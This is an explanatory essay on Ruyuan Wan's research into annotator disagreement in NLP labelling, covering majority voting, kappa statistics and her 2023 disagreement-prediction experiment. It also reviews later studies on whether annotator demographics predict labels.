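# Ruyuan Wan on annotator disagreement and pluralistic alignment

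## Why annotators disagree, and why Wan wants to keep the disagreement

Ruyuan Wan is a doctoral researcher at Pennsylvania State University who works between natural language processing (NLP) and human-computer interaction. Much of her research concerns annotators, the people who label texts so that developers can train or test a model on them. Annotators often disagree, and developers have usually taken a vote and discarded the losing answers. Wan and her co-authors argue that on many questions those answers are worth keeping. She is also on the organizing committee of the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop (2026), which covers how to design AI systems that reflect the differing values of many people instead of one averaged preference.

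Wan studied at the University of Minnesota from 2016 to 2022, earning a statistics degree and master's degrees in linguistics and data science (Wan, 2024, *Ruyuan Wan CV*). Her best-known paper, on predicting how much annotators will disagree about a text, came out of Minnesota's NLP lab. She then spent two years at the University of Notre Dame, where she took a master's in computer science and engineering under Karla Badillo-Urquiola, and moved to Penn State in 2024 for a doctorate in informatics with Ting-Hao "Kenneth" Huang. During a later internship at IBM Research, she worked on the study that Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) published as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. Red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it produce harmful output. Nearly all her published work on annotation is co-authored, so the views in it belong to her and her co-authors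 jointly.

### What a majority vote throws away

To build a labelled dataset, researchers write a question with a list of permitted answers, show each text to several annotators (often three to five) and collect their answers. The most common answer is called the majority label. Researchers usually train the model on that label alone and later grade the model against it.

*Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) gives an example from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of social media posts that annotators judged for offensiveness. The post describes abortion, contraceptives and feminism as parts of a plot to lower the population. Two annotators, both white liberal women in their early thirties, judged it inoffensive. The third, a 29-year-old Hispanic woman with moderately liberal politics, judged it offensive. The majority label is therefore "inoffensive". The disagreement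 score, the share of annotators who did not choose the majority label, would be 1/3. If a dataset keeps only the majority label, a model is trained on this post as if all three annotators had judged it inoffensive.

The case is odder still because the corpus's creators asked whether a post could be considered "offensive to anyone". If the third annotator was offended herself, the answer is yes, even though the other two voted no.

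Voting can also add errors. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that different annotators label different texts, so a phrase may count as hate speech in one sentence and as acceptable in the next merely because different people voted. Suppose 30% of the annotators in a pool would find a certain phrase offensive, and each text containing it goes to three annotators drawn at random from that pool. About 34% of the time (0.7³), all three will accept the phrase and the record will show perfect agreement. About 22% of the time, at least two will object and the label will be "offensive". A model trained on those labels then has to learn them as if the difference lay in the text.

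### Error, ambiguity and values

Some disagreement isn't worth keeping. When an annotator clicks the wrong button or stops reading the posts, the resulting disagreement carries no information about the text or about anyone's opinion. Majority voting is good at filtering out this kind of noise.

Annotators also disagree when text is ambiguous. Wan and her co-authors reproduce this sentence from a set of restaurant and shop reviews: "Had to remind him to toast the sandwich." Four annotators called it negative and one called it neutral. Both readings are plausible, and a developer can see from the split that the sentence leans towards complaint without quite being one, so a model that labelled it "negative" with complete confidence would be slightly wrong.

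Differences between annotators also cause disagreement. Davani and colleagues cite interviews with annotators who labelled aggression in gang-related tweets, in which members of the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and reached different judgements from graduate students. They also cite evidence that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagree with crowd workers about hate speech. Such disagreement is signal, because it would recur if the same people labelled the same texts again, and because a developer can learn from it how different readers will receive a post. A vote on a general crowd-work platform will reliably erase it, since few people there have the relevant experience.

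Disagreement can also reflect prejudice. Wan, Kim and Kang cite research in which annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs were more likely to label African American English as toxic. Keeping every annotator's labels means keeping theirs too. Recording a view doesn't oblige anyone to build a model that acts on it, but someone must still decide whose judgement the model should follow, and that can't be determined from the data.

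The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors, and the task factors include the researchers' own instructions. Vague instructions produce disagreement that is mostly noise, since rewriting them can remove it. But a 2-to-1 vote looks the same whatever caused it. In *From Noise to Nuance*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a remedy from the social sciences, where researchers who code interviews by hand expect to differ and discuss why. They compared that tradition with 101 papers on subjective annotation and recommend, among other things, that annotators write down the reason for each label. A reason can expose a misreading, or show that the annotator understood the text and objects to it. Collecting reasons costs money, and the researchers present their recommendations as a toolbox for projects where quality matters enough to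 pay for it.

### How noise became signal

The argument is older than Wan's work. In 2011 the linguist Cecilia Ovesdotter Alm argued that a single real ground truth is neither achievable nor essential in subjective tasks, where competent people can label the same item differently without anyone being wrong. She argued that researchers should think in terms of acceptable answers, and that there may be several.

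Davani and colleagues turned this into a working model ten years later. In their preferred design, a shared part turns each text into a numerical representation and learns from all the annotations. Each annotator also has a separate output, which learns only from that person's labels. The model predicts how each of 18 annotators would judge a social media post for hate speech, or how each of 82 would judge a post for an emotion such as anger. Across seven yes-or-no tasks, it matched or beat an ordinary model trained on majority labels at predicting the majority label, and the spread among its predicted votes tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of uncertainty. But Wan, Kim and Kang object that a majority label, even as a final target, does not always represent every acceptable answer.

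The most useful qualification comes from Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), who distinguish two ways of instructing annotators in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Annotators give their own view in descriptive annotation and apply a rule from the guidelines in prescriptive annotation. To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. A control group answered the second question with only a short definition.

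They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The "personally felt" group agreed 73.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.20 because one answer was so much more common than the other that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. With detailed guidelines, kappa rose to 0.78. The control group's kappa was 0.15, so a bare definition did not help. Low values are common in this line of work. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.27 for a well-known emotion dataset and 0.46 for a hate speech dataset.

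The annotators in the guidelines group may all have kept their own views of what is hateful, since they were applying someone else's rule. A company that wants to enforce one content policy has good reason to ask for that. Röttger and colleagues hold that neither surveying annotators' opinions nor having them apply a policy is better in itself. They object to collecting data without choosing between the two, because the resulting data neither surveys opinion nor encodes a policy.

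In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, the NLP researcher Barbara Plank (2022) argued that people who try to minimize variation wrongly assume a ground truth exists. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) went further in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, arguing that variation deserves preserving as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), whether or not it makes a model more robust. In 2026 the view that variation is worth preserving is close to orthodox among people who write about annotation. The PANDORA Workshop's *Call for Papers*, for a meeting at a major NLP conference that October, describes disagreement as often "not just annotation noise, but a meaningful signal".

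In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that, in practice, annotation still mostly treats disagreement as a technical fault. Their review is interpretive and doesn't estimate how many projects discard dissent. They also describe a reason to distrust some of the recorded agreement. Crowd workers report that requesters reject and refuse to pay for answers that differ from what they expect, so workers learn to guess the expected answer. Keeping individual votes would not recover the dissent that annotators were afraid to enter.

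### What Wan, Kim and Kang claim

In the published abstract of their 2023 paper, Wan and colleagues write that annotators' diverse voices "may represent the true distribution of people's opinions" on subjective matters. In the body, they warn that majority voting raises the risk of discarding minority voices.

The "may" in the first claim is an important qualification, because three votes can't show how public opinion on a post is distributed. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative spread would take dozens if not hundreds of annotators per text. The makeup of the pool matters too. The authors report that 82% of the annotators behind the offensiveness corpus were white and 63% were liberal. Keeping their votes preserves more than a majority label does, but it shows only the spread of opinion within that pool, not among people in general.

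The warning about minorities is stronger, though "minority" has two meanings in it. A lone dissenter on a post is in the minority of the votes, but she speaks for a social minority only if people like her tend to dissent in the same direction. The abortion post is consistent with that, since the dissenter was the only Hispanic annotator of the three. However, she was also the youngest and the least firmly liberal, and one post can't show which of these explains her vote. A more modest claim holds without any assumption about demographics: nobody can check whether a group tends to dissent together once the individual votes are gone.

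### A dataset where the annotators settled everything

Wan's own later practice is a good test. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) studied coded language, in which writers disguise their meaning so that readers have to decode it. Some Chinese-speaking customers write negative reviews on Google Maps this way. "Newspaper eat" is nonsense in English, but the Chinese for it, *bao chi*, sounds like *bu hao chi* ("not tasty") said quickly. Their dataset, CodedLang, has 7,744 reviews, 900 of which contain coded language of seven kinds, from homophones to emoji. Such reviews are rare. They found 19 among the first 5,391 they read, so they built a dictionary of known codes, searched a larger collection with it, added the new codes they found, and repeated the search until it found nothing more.

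Wan labelled every review, and Changye Li then did the same independently. Their kappa on whether a review was coded was 0.99 before any discussion. If each marked about 900 reviews as coded, they disagreed on at most about 16 reviews in the whole set. They discussed their disagreements and released the labels they settled on, which appears to be the kind of procedure that hides disagreement.

It is hard to call this inconsistent, though. Whether a post is offensive depends on who reads it, but a reviewer either disguised a word or didn't, and readers' opinions are at best evidence of which. Most of the recurring disputes concerned dialect. One expression that looked like code turned out to be a Beijing term for pulling strings, and the annotators agreed once they knew this. Reviewers' star ratings also provide an outside check on the decodings, which judgments of offensiveness lack. Replacing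 coded expressions with their decoded meanings helped four of the five language models tested predict the ratings more accurately. GPT-5-mini's mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and true ratings) fell from 0.68 to 0.55, for instance, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rose very slightly.

Marking a model wrong also requires a right answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025, was the best of the five at spotting coded reviews. It scored 78 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision (the share of reviews it flagged that were actually coded) and recall (the share of coded reviews it caught).

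Wan's position also allows for discussion. *From Noise to Nuance* describes a study of irony in tweets where agreement began at a kappa of 0.37. The researchers resolved part of the disagreement by discussing the cases and sharpening their definition, and recorded part of it with a new label for ambiguous tweets. Two experts then reached a kappa of 0.92.

Still, the 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both annotators helped write the definition they were applying. That makes them more like Röttger's guidelines group than like two strangers who happen to agree. Intention is a fact about the writer, but the boundary between dialect and code is partly the authors' choice, and they concede that other researchers might have drawn it elsewhere. The annotators' disagreements clustered along that boundary. By the reasoning of Wan's 2025 paper, this makes the disputed reviews worth flagging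 in the data, where a later researcher with a different view of dialect could find them.

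## Predicting disagreement from text and demographics: the 2023 experiment

Keeping every vote is useful only if each text gets several votes, and collecting them costs money. In *Everyone's Voice Matters*, Wan and colleagues concluded that a language model can estimate beforehand how much annotators will disagree about a text, and that it does better when it also has the annotators' demographics. The evidence for the benefit of demographics comes mainly from one comparison, though, and something else could explain most of the gain it shows.

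### Measuring a split

Suppose N annotators label a text, and r is the share of them who chose the majority label. The paper defines two targets for a model to predict:

binary label = 1 if r < 1, and 0 if r = 1

disagreement score = 1 − r

The binary label records only whether anyone dissented.

One of the paper's examples is the sentence "It's okay to have abortion", from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday moral rules. Five annotators estimated how many people would agree with it. Three answered "controversial", one called it a common belief, and one said that people occasionally think it. The majority's share is 3/5, so the binary label is 1 and the disagreement score is 2/5. The score ignores how far apart the answers are, so it would still be 2/5 if both dissenters had chosen "universally true". The three annotators who answered "controversial" agree that the public is divided,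 but they may still disagree about abortion itself.

Under this formula a score can never reach 1, because the winning answer always has at least one vote. Three annotators can only produce 0, 1/3 or 2/3. Yet the scores visible in *SBIC Disagreement*, the offensiveness data released by Wan, Kim and Kang, are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the paper prints 0.5 and 1 beside some of these posts. The researchers may have divided the number of dissenters by N − 1 instead of N, which would produce these values. The released Social Chemistry scores come in quarters, which fits the same rule with five annotators. Dividing by N − 1 would be a harmless rescaling within each dataset, but it would inflate squared errors by different amounts for three and five annotators, so the errors would not be closely comparable across datasets.

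### What the text alone predicts

The researchers used five datasets. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), three annotators per post answered yes, maybe or no when asked whether it was offensive. The other four datasets, with five annotators per text, are Social Chemistry; Scruples-dilemmas, where annotators picked the less ethical of two unrelated actions; DynaSent, where they labeled Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral; and Wikipedia Politeness, where they rated the politeness of editors' requests from 1 to 25.

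For the last of these, the researchers reduced the ratings to "polite" and "impolite", which hides some of the disagreement. For example, one request asked where somebody had learned English and why they were learning a third language. Its ratings were 5, 13, 9, 11 and 11. All five count as impolite, even the 13, which is the midpoint of the scale, so the disagreement score is 0.

Wan and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on each dataset. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Here the model reads a text and outputs a number, and training adjusts the model to shrink the mean squared error (MSE). With nothing but the text as input, it did as follows:

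| Dataset | Disagreement score: F1 | Disagreement score: MSE | Binary label: F1 | Binary label: MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 66.0 | 0.086 | 61.5 | 0.309 |
| Social Chemistry | 52.3 | 0.056 | 0.0 | 0.905 |
| Dilemmas | 34.2 | 0.165 | 0.0 | 0.330 |
| DynaSent | 11.8 | 0.114 | 74.9 | 0.361 |
| Politeness | 56.8 | 0.110 | 55.9 | 0.490 |

The zeros mean that the model never predicted disagreement. If a model always answers 0, its MSE equals the share of texts whose true label is 1, so about 90% of the Social Chemistry rules in the test had at least one dissenter. A model that always answered 1 would have scored an F1 of about 95. The authors conclude that the binary label is unreliable for these two datasets, but a failed training run seems an equally good explanation, at least for Social Chemistry.

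MSE is a better measure than F1 for the disagreement scores, and Wan and colleagues say they prefer it. To compute F1, they had to sort each predicted score into a category, and a small error can put a score in the wrong one. In the paper's appendix, for example, BERT, an older model, got an F1 of 25.2 on Social Chemistry, less than half of RoBERTa's, though its MSE was nearly as good (0.061 against 0.056).

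The MSE of 0.086 is hard to judge because the authors found no earlier disagreement predictor to compare theirs with, and they don't report the simplest baseline, guessing the average score for every text. The released data allows a rough check. Of the first 100 rows in *SBIC Disagreement*, 65 have a score of 0, 29 have 0.5 and 6 have 1. Guessing the average of about 0.2 for all of them would give an MSE of about 0.090, barely worse than the model's. The same calculation on 100 of the released Social Chemistry scores gives about 0.05, slightly better than the model's 0.056.

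These samples are small and may differ from the test sets. The model also did somewhat better at guessing whether anyone would dissent. It was wrong on about 31% of the SBIC posts, while calling every post uncontested would be wrong on about 35%, judging by the same 100 rows. Still, this improvement is much smaller than the paper's conclusion that disagreement is "fairly predictable from the text" would suggest.

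### Adding the annotators

Only SBIC and Social Chemistry record who the annotators were. Both give age, gender and race. SBIC adds politics and Social Chemistry adds education.

The researchers supplied this information in two ways. In the group setup, they joined each text to a single string listing all its annotators' details, so each text remained one example. In the personal setup, they joined the text to one annotator's details at a time, so a text with three annotators became three examples. All three had the whole group's disagreement score as their target.

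The paper illustrates this with a racist joke that three white women, aged 22, 34 and 57, all labelled the same way. The group setup has one example with all three women, while the personal setup has three examples with one woman each. Every example contains the joke and has a score of 0.

The researchers also tried writing the demographics both as a list ("age: 22, politics: liberal") and as an ordinary sentence, but the format made little difference. The table gives the better of the two results for each measure.

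| Dataset | Input | F1 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Text only | 66.0 | 0.086 |
| SBIC | Text and group demographics | 65.4 | 0.086 |
| SBIC | Text and personal demographics | 85.6 | 0.033 |
| Social Chemistry | Text only | 52.3 | 0.056 |
| Social Chemistry | Text and group demographics | 16.9 | 0.065 |
| Social Chemistry | Text and personal demographics | 50.7 | 0.009 |

Adding group demographics left the SBIC results about the same and made the Social Chemistry results worse. Adding personal demographics cut the MSE by about 60% on SBIC and by more than 80% on Social Chemistry. But F1 on Social Chemistry was never higher than the text-only model's, whichever way the researchers added the demographics.

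### Did the demographics produce the gain?

The single profile in the personal setup seemed to help enormously, while the full list of annotators in the group setup was useless. This is puzzling because the group setup contains all the information in the personal setup, and more. Disagreement is a relation between people, so if a model could predict it from who was voting, it ought to benefit most from seeing everyone who voted. Knowing that one of three annotators was a liberal white woman of 34 is very little help in predicting whether the other two will disagree with her.

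Perhaps RoBERTa handled the longer inputs poorly. Wan and colleagues suggest that the personal setup may work better because it imitates real annotation, in which people label texts without knowing about each other. They also mention that the setup may amount to oversampling, which means showing a model the same examples more often. Training ran through the data 15 times, so in the personal setup a training text with three annotators appeared up to 45 times, and one with five appeared up to 75 times.

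A worse problem arises if copies of the same text appeared in both the training and test data. A model could then repeat the score it had learned for that text in training. The result would look like a large gain from demographics even if the model had learned nothing about them.

This would happen almost automatically if the researchers made the copies first and then divided them at random. Suppose 83% of the copies went into training, the proportion in *Dilemmas_Disagreement*, the version of the dilemmas data that Wan released on Hugging Face. About 97% of SBIC test examples would then have at least one copy in the training set, as would more than 99.9% of those from Social Chemistry, which has five copies of each text. MSE did fall more on Social Chemistry, as one would expect if the model were recalling texts.

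It is unclear whether the researchers divided the data this way. The paper doesn't explain how they assigned the copies, and the documentation for their code lists the datasets and trained models but gives no rule for splitting the data. The released SBIC data keeps each annotator's details beside the post, but the Social Chemistry release, which Wan, Kim and Kang describe in *SChem_Disagreement*, contains only texts and disagreement labels, so nobody can rebuild the personal setup from that release alone.

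Two fairly easy experiments that the paper doesn't report would help. One would keep all the copies of a text on the same side of the split. The other would copy each text three or five times without adding any demographics, to see how much of the gain remains.

It does report a test that bears on the question. In the appendix, Wan and colleagues gave the Social Chemistry model the text and just one fact about the annotator:

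| Input | F1 | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Text and age | 49.39 | 0.008 |
| Text and education | 47.04 | 0.009 |
| Text and race | 47.04 | 0.009 |
| Text and gender | 47.04 | 0.008 |
| Text and all four (best format) | 50.7 | 0.009 |
| All four without the text | 14.0 | 0.134 |

Wan and coauthors stress that the full set of demographics gave the best F1, by a little over one point. But any single trait was enough to cut the MSE from 0.056 to 0.009 or less. That would be very strange if the traits themselves mattered. Gender is a poor predictor of education, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if each trait separately carried nearly all the information a model needs to predict disagreement. It is even stranger that education, race and gender gave identical F1 scores. Both results make sense if the model was mostly recognizing copied texts and paying little attention to whatever came before them.

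Predictions from demographics without the text were poor on both datasets, with an MSE of 0.172 on SBIC, which is worse than guessing the average. The authors also warn against this setup because it may encourage people to assume that members of a group always hold the same opinion, whatever the text.

The authors applied LIME, a method for estimating which words in an input affected a prediction, and found some evidence that the model used the annotators' demographics. Adding demographics did not always improve the prediction, however. For a sentence about two strong men moving furniture, it moved the predicted score from 0.223 to 0.096, closer to the true score of 0. For a complaint about the television series *13 Reasons Why*, it moved the predicted score from 0.332 to 0.01, further from the true score of 0.5.

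The personal setup predicts disagreement much better than text alone, but the paper gives little reason to credit demographics for it.

### The 140 invented annotators

The paper's other question is whether a given disagreement comes from the text or from the people who happened to label it. If three annotators disagree about a post, almost any three people might disagree about it, or the researchers might have drawn an unusual three.

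To separate these cases, Wan and colleagues invented 140 annotator profiles by combining four genders, seven ethnicities and five age ranges. They took about 600 texts from each of the two datasets with demographics, paired every text with every profile, and used the trained predictor to estimate a disagreement score for each pair. They then calculated the mean and variance of each text's 140 scores.

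They reasoned that if the predictions vary widely between profiles and differ greatly from the real annotators' score, the original disagreement probably depended on who those annotators were. If the predictions stay close together and near the original score, the text itself is controversial (or uncontroversial) to all sorts of people.

On Social Chemistry, most texts formed clusters that matched their original scores, while the clusters on SBIC were less distinct. One exception was the sentence "It is understandable to want to spend holidays with family." Its real annotators had a disagreement score of 0.5, but the average prediction across the invented profiles was 0.04. Wan and coauthors take outliers like this as a sign that different annotators would have disagreed less.

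That may be right about the holidays, since it's hard to imagine much of a dispute over them. But a prediction of 0.04 for a text with a true score of 0.5 could also simply be wrong. The simulation can't be used to determine which explanation is correct, because that would require new votes from real people.

The low variance elsewhere is even harder to interpret. In the personal setup, the model was trained on each text paired with several different annotators but always the same score, so training rewarded it for giving the same answer whoever the annotator was. Its similar answers for 140 invented annotators may reflect only that training. If the 600 texts included some from the training set, the neat clusters could again be the result of memorization.

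For each invented annotator, such as a Hispanic woman in her fifties, the model predicts how divided a group that included her would be over a post, without any information about the other members. It doesn't predict whether she would find the post offensive, so adding up 140 such predictions can't give the opinion of a more diverse crowd.

The model had few examples of some of these groups. Wan and colleagues report that SBIC's annotators were 82% white and about 4% each Asian, Hispanic and Black, and that 1% were non-binary. Social Chemistry's annotators were 89% white and 7% Black, with the other five ethnicities making up about 4% combined. Women made up 55% of them and men 45%. Half of the 140 profiles are transgender or non-binary, so on Social Chemistry the model made predictions for 70 profiles with practically no examples of their gender to learn from.

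The profiles also leave out politics and education, though the models were trained with one or the other. Omitting politics is odd because the texts include posts about abortion and feminism. The paper justifies crossing the traits by citing intersectionality, the theory that people's perspectives depend on the combination of their social categories. But a model can learn the effect of a combination only from people who have it, and for many of these combinations there were few or none.

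### Whom to hire, and how many

Wan and colleagues propose using a disagreement predictor to decide how many annotators to hire for each text and whom to hire. A project could hire one or two annotators for a text that looks uncontroversial and five or more for one that looks divisive. To decide whom to hire, it could simulate different groups and find the texts on which their members are likely to disagree.

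The first idea is sensible and doesn't need demographics. Annotation budgets are limited, and paying for a fifth opinion on an uncontroversial text, such as a weather report, wastes money. But if the model wrongly predicts that everyone will agree about a post, the project hires one annotator and never finds out that others would have objected. A project could catch some of these errors by sending a random sample of the "uncontroversial" texts to a full panel.

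The second idea depends much more on the demographic results, particularly the simulation, so there is less reason to rely on it. It also requires a project to collect personal information about its workers. The authors urge care with this information and acknowledge that systems trained on demographics might become biased towards certain groups.

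## Later experiments: do demographics explain disagreement?

Wan worked on two more studies of disagreement in 2023, and other researchers have since tested demographic prediction with more annotators and stricter controls. Demographic groups of annotators differ on average, but a person's age, race, gender and education are little help in predicting how that person will label a text. Whether they help predict disagreement is less settled, and Wan and her co-authors have a fairly good reply on that point.

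### A competition entry

SemEval is an annual competition in which research teams build systems for the same language tasks. Wan and Karla Badillo-Urquiola, her supervisor at Notre Dame, entered its 2023 contest on learning from disagreement under the name dragonfly_captain. Systems had to predict how the annotators' votes on each text would split. The organizers, Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023), describe the four datasets in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*:

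| Dataset | Texts and question | Annotators | Recorded facts about annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | 1,120 English tweets; hate speech | 6 | Muslim immigrant or control group |
| ArMIS | 943 Arabic tweets; sexism | 3 | Gender and politics |
| ConvAbuse | 4,050 English chatbot conversations; abuse | 8 | None |
| MD-Agreement | 10,753 English tweets; offensiveness | Over 800 | None |

The main score was cross-entropy, which penalizes a system heavily for being confident and wrong, so lower is better. The official results list dragonfly_captain only on ConvAbuse, where it came 22nd of 23 teams with 0.788. The winner scored 0.185, and a system that gave every conversation a 50% chance of being abusive would have scored 0.693. Yet dragonfly_captain's F1 against the majority label was 91.7, less than three points below the best. Apparently the system, which was meant to capture disagreement,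 usually predicted the majority label but was far too confident in it.

Wan and Badillo-Urquiola report that their model struggled with minority languages. Arabic was the only language in the contest besides English, so the evidence is one small dataset, ArMIS. It was hard for every team, and the best team's cross-entropy on it was 0.469. Even a perfect prediction has a higher cross-entropy on a dataset whose annotators often disagree, so a worse score on ArMIS than on ConvAbuse doesn't show that the language was the problem.

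Wan and Badillo-Urquiola also conclude that demographics matter to how people interpret such texts. As the table shows, only nine people in the contest data could provide evidence for this. The six HS-Brexit annotators were three Muslim immigrants and a control group of three. Leonardelli and colleagues report that whenever the two groups completely disagreed, all three immigrants saw hate and nobody in the control group did. The three ArMIS annotators were a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman, so nobody can tell whether politics, gender or personality explains their differences.

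### Estimating the missing votes

Most annotators label very few of the texts in a dataset. SBIC, for example, has about 45,000 posts and 304 annotators, but only three labels per post. In a table with a row for each post and a column for each annotator, about 99% of the cells would be empty. In *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023) tried to fill these cells by imputation, which means estimating the missing labels from the available data.

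None of their three methods uses demographics. The most successful overall, neural collaborative filtering, works much like a film recommender. It gives each annotator and each text a short list of numbers, then trains a neural network to reproduce the known labels from those lists. If two annotators have usually given the same labels, the network can use one's label for a new text to estimate the other's. Neither this method nor the second, kernel matrix factorization, uses the wording of the text. The third, Davani and colleagues' model with a separate output for each annotator, does take the text as input.

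Imputing ratings with collaborative filtering lowered the average variance of a text's labels on all six versions of the datasets, including by 0.31 on a five-point sentiment scale and by 7.0 on the 25-point politeness scale. This is expected of a method tuned to minimize squared error, since the safest prediction for an unpredictable annotator is near the average. On politeness, the disagreement score rose by 0.18 even as the variance fell, because imputed ratings on a 25-point scale can be closer together and still differ.

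The researchers then trained a model either on real labels alone or on the filled-in table, and tested how well it predicted individuals' real votes. Imputation mostly made the predictions worse. On politeness requests, F1 fell from 48.1 to 35.2 where there was little disagreement and from 19.3 to 12.1 where there was the most. On posts from the social network Gab, F1 for hate speech fell from 71.7 to 65.4 where annotators disagreed most. The only improvement was on Gab posts where annotators mostly agreed, and it was very small (from 96.5 to 96.8).

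It did better in a test with ChatGPT. For each dataset, the researchers took the 30 annotators with the fewest labels and hid one label from each. They gave ChatGPT up to 30 of the person's real labels, 30 imputed ones, or both, and asked it to predict the hidden label. The F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Real labels | Imputed labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 31 | 60 | 58 |
| Social Chemistry, 5 labels per text | 49 | 65 | 60 |
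| Social Chemistry, 50 labels per text | 53 | 56 | 50 |
| SBIC | 93 | 95 | 95 |
| Gab hate speech | 85 | 86 | 75 |
| Politeness | 14 | 7 | 13 |

The gains on sentiment and on the larger Social Chemistry set are big. The others are too small to mean much, because each score covers just 30 predictions and is the best from several prompt wordings. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that imputation helped by giving ChatGPT more examples. But ChatGPT had the most examples when the prompt included both kinds of label, and it then did worse on four of the six datasets than with imputed labels alone.

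They also warn that synthetic opinions might discourage developers from asking real people. Their results give a good reason to keep asking, since the imputed votes understate how much people differ.

### Groups differ on average

The POPQUORN dataset provides some of the clearest evidence of group differences. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 262 people, matched to the US population by sex, age and race, to rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments from 1 to 5. After controlling for which comment each person had read, they found that Black annotators rated comments about 0.29 points higher than white annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them about 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Ratings did not differ significantly by education or between men and women.

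The analysis probably overstates how certain these differences are. Each person rated about 50 comments, but the model controlled only for the comment, so it treated one unusually sensitive person's 50 ratings almost as if they came from 50 people. Not every group difference reflects a difference in values, either. Pei and Jurgens also found differences by race, age and education on reading-comprehension questions, which have right answers.

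Even if the differences are real, they may not help predict an individual's vote. In a hypothetical example, 100 older and 100 younger annotators judge one post, and 45 of the older annotators but only 30 of the younger ones call it offensive. A model that isn't given the annotators' ages should predict "not offensive" for everyone, which is right for 125 of the 200 people, or 62.5%. A model that is given their ages should make the same predictions, because 55 of the older annotators and 70 of the younger ones voted "not offensive". Age explains only about 2.4% of the variance in these votes.

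Age is still useful for estimating what each age group thinks. A developer who knows only the overall figure of 37.5% will be off by 7.5 percentage points for both groups, and knowing the figures by age removes that error.

Social scientists use the term ecological fallacy for inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. Pei and Jurgens can therefore be right that groups differ even if demographic models fail to predict individuals.

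### Tests on individual votes

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, used 111,780 judgements from 5,002 annotators on whether online comments were toxic. They started with Davani and colleagues' design and added a layer for each demographic group, so that all women, for instance, shared one layer. As a control, they shuffled people between groups at random, which kept the model the same size but made the groups meaningless.

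The real demographic groups did no better than the shuffled ones. On women's votes, F1 was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with the real gender groups and 62.41 with shuffled groups. None of the differences tested, by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, was statistically significant.

The model already learned from each annotator's own votes, so the experiments tested only whether demographics add useful information beyond those votes. The researchers also examined one trait at a time, and they acknowledge that combinations might matter more.

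Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues dealt with both limits in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which cites the 2023 paper by Wan, Kim and Kang as closely related work. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model from 2024, on about 147,000 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They gave the model either the text alone or the text with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

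When the test contained new texts but familiar annotators, demographics improved the predictions. Annotator ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. When the test contained new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. If the model had learned how, say, older women tend to judge politeness, it should have been able to apply this to an older woman it had not seen.

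Orlikowski and colleagues explained the improvement by comparing annotators who had a unique combination of traits with those who had a common one. The improvement came mainly from annotators with unique combinations, because their profiles let the model identify them individually and use their earlier labels.

In the 2023 experiment, Wan and colleagues gave exact ages, such as 36, which identify people better than age bands do. A model could use such a profile to recognize an annotator without learning anything about 36-year-olds in general.

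### Which results really conflict?

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, used the same source of data as the 2023 toxicity study but reached the opposite conclusion. They combined many traits, including politics and religion, and trained their model to treat annotators as similar if they gave the same text the same label. The model's F1 on individual toxicity votes was 64.5, compared with 48.6 for a model given only the text.

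Much of that gap has little to do with demographics. The text-only model had learned from majority labels, which put it at a disadvantage in predicting individual votes. It did much better when the researchers used RoBERTa to represent the text, and the gap shrank to 3.2 points on toxicity (64.5 against 61.3) and 0.8 on hate speech (71.0 against 70.2). Nearly all the hate speech annotators in the test, and about two-thirds of the toxicity annotators, had also appeared in training. With so many traits per person, the profiles could again have let the model identify individual annotators.

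Zhang and Çöltekin argue that the 2023 toxicity study failed because about 20 votes per person are too few to train a separate output for each annotator. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to *Beyond Demographics*, whose model had no separate outputs.

Tahaei and Bergler (2025) found a similar pattern in a smaller study, *Demographic Features for Annotation-Aware Classification*. They trained a model on tweets, each labelled for sexism by six people. Adding demographics and individual labels raised F1 on the majority label from 80 to 83. But on individual votes, the demographic model scored 74 or 75, depending on the version, and a model with individual labels but no demographics scored 75. They accept that the improvement seems to come from learning from several labels per text, not from demographics alone.

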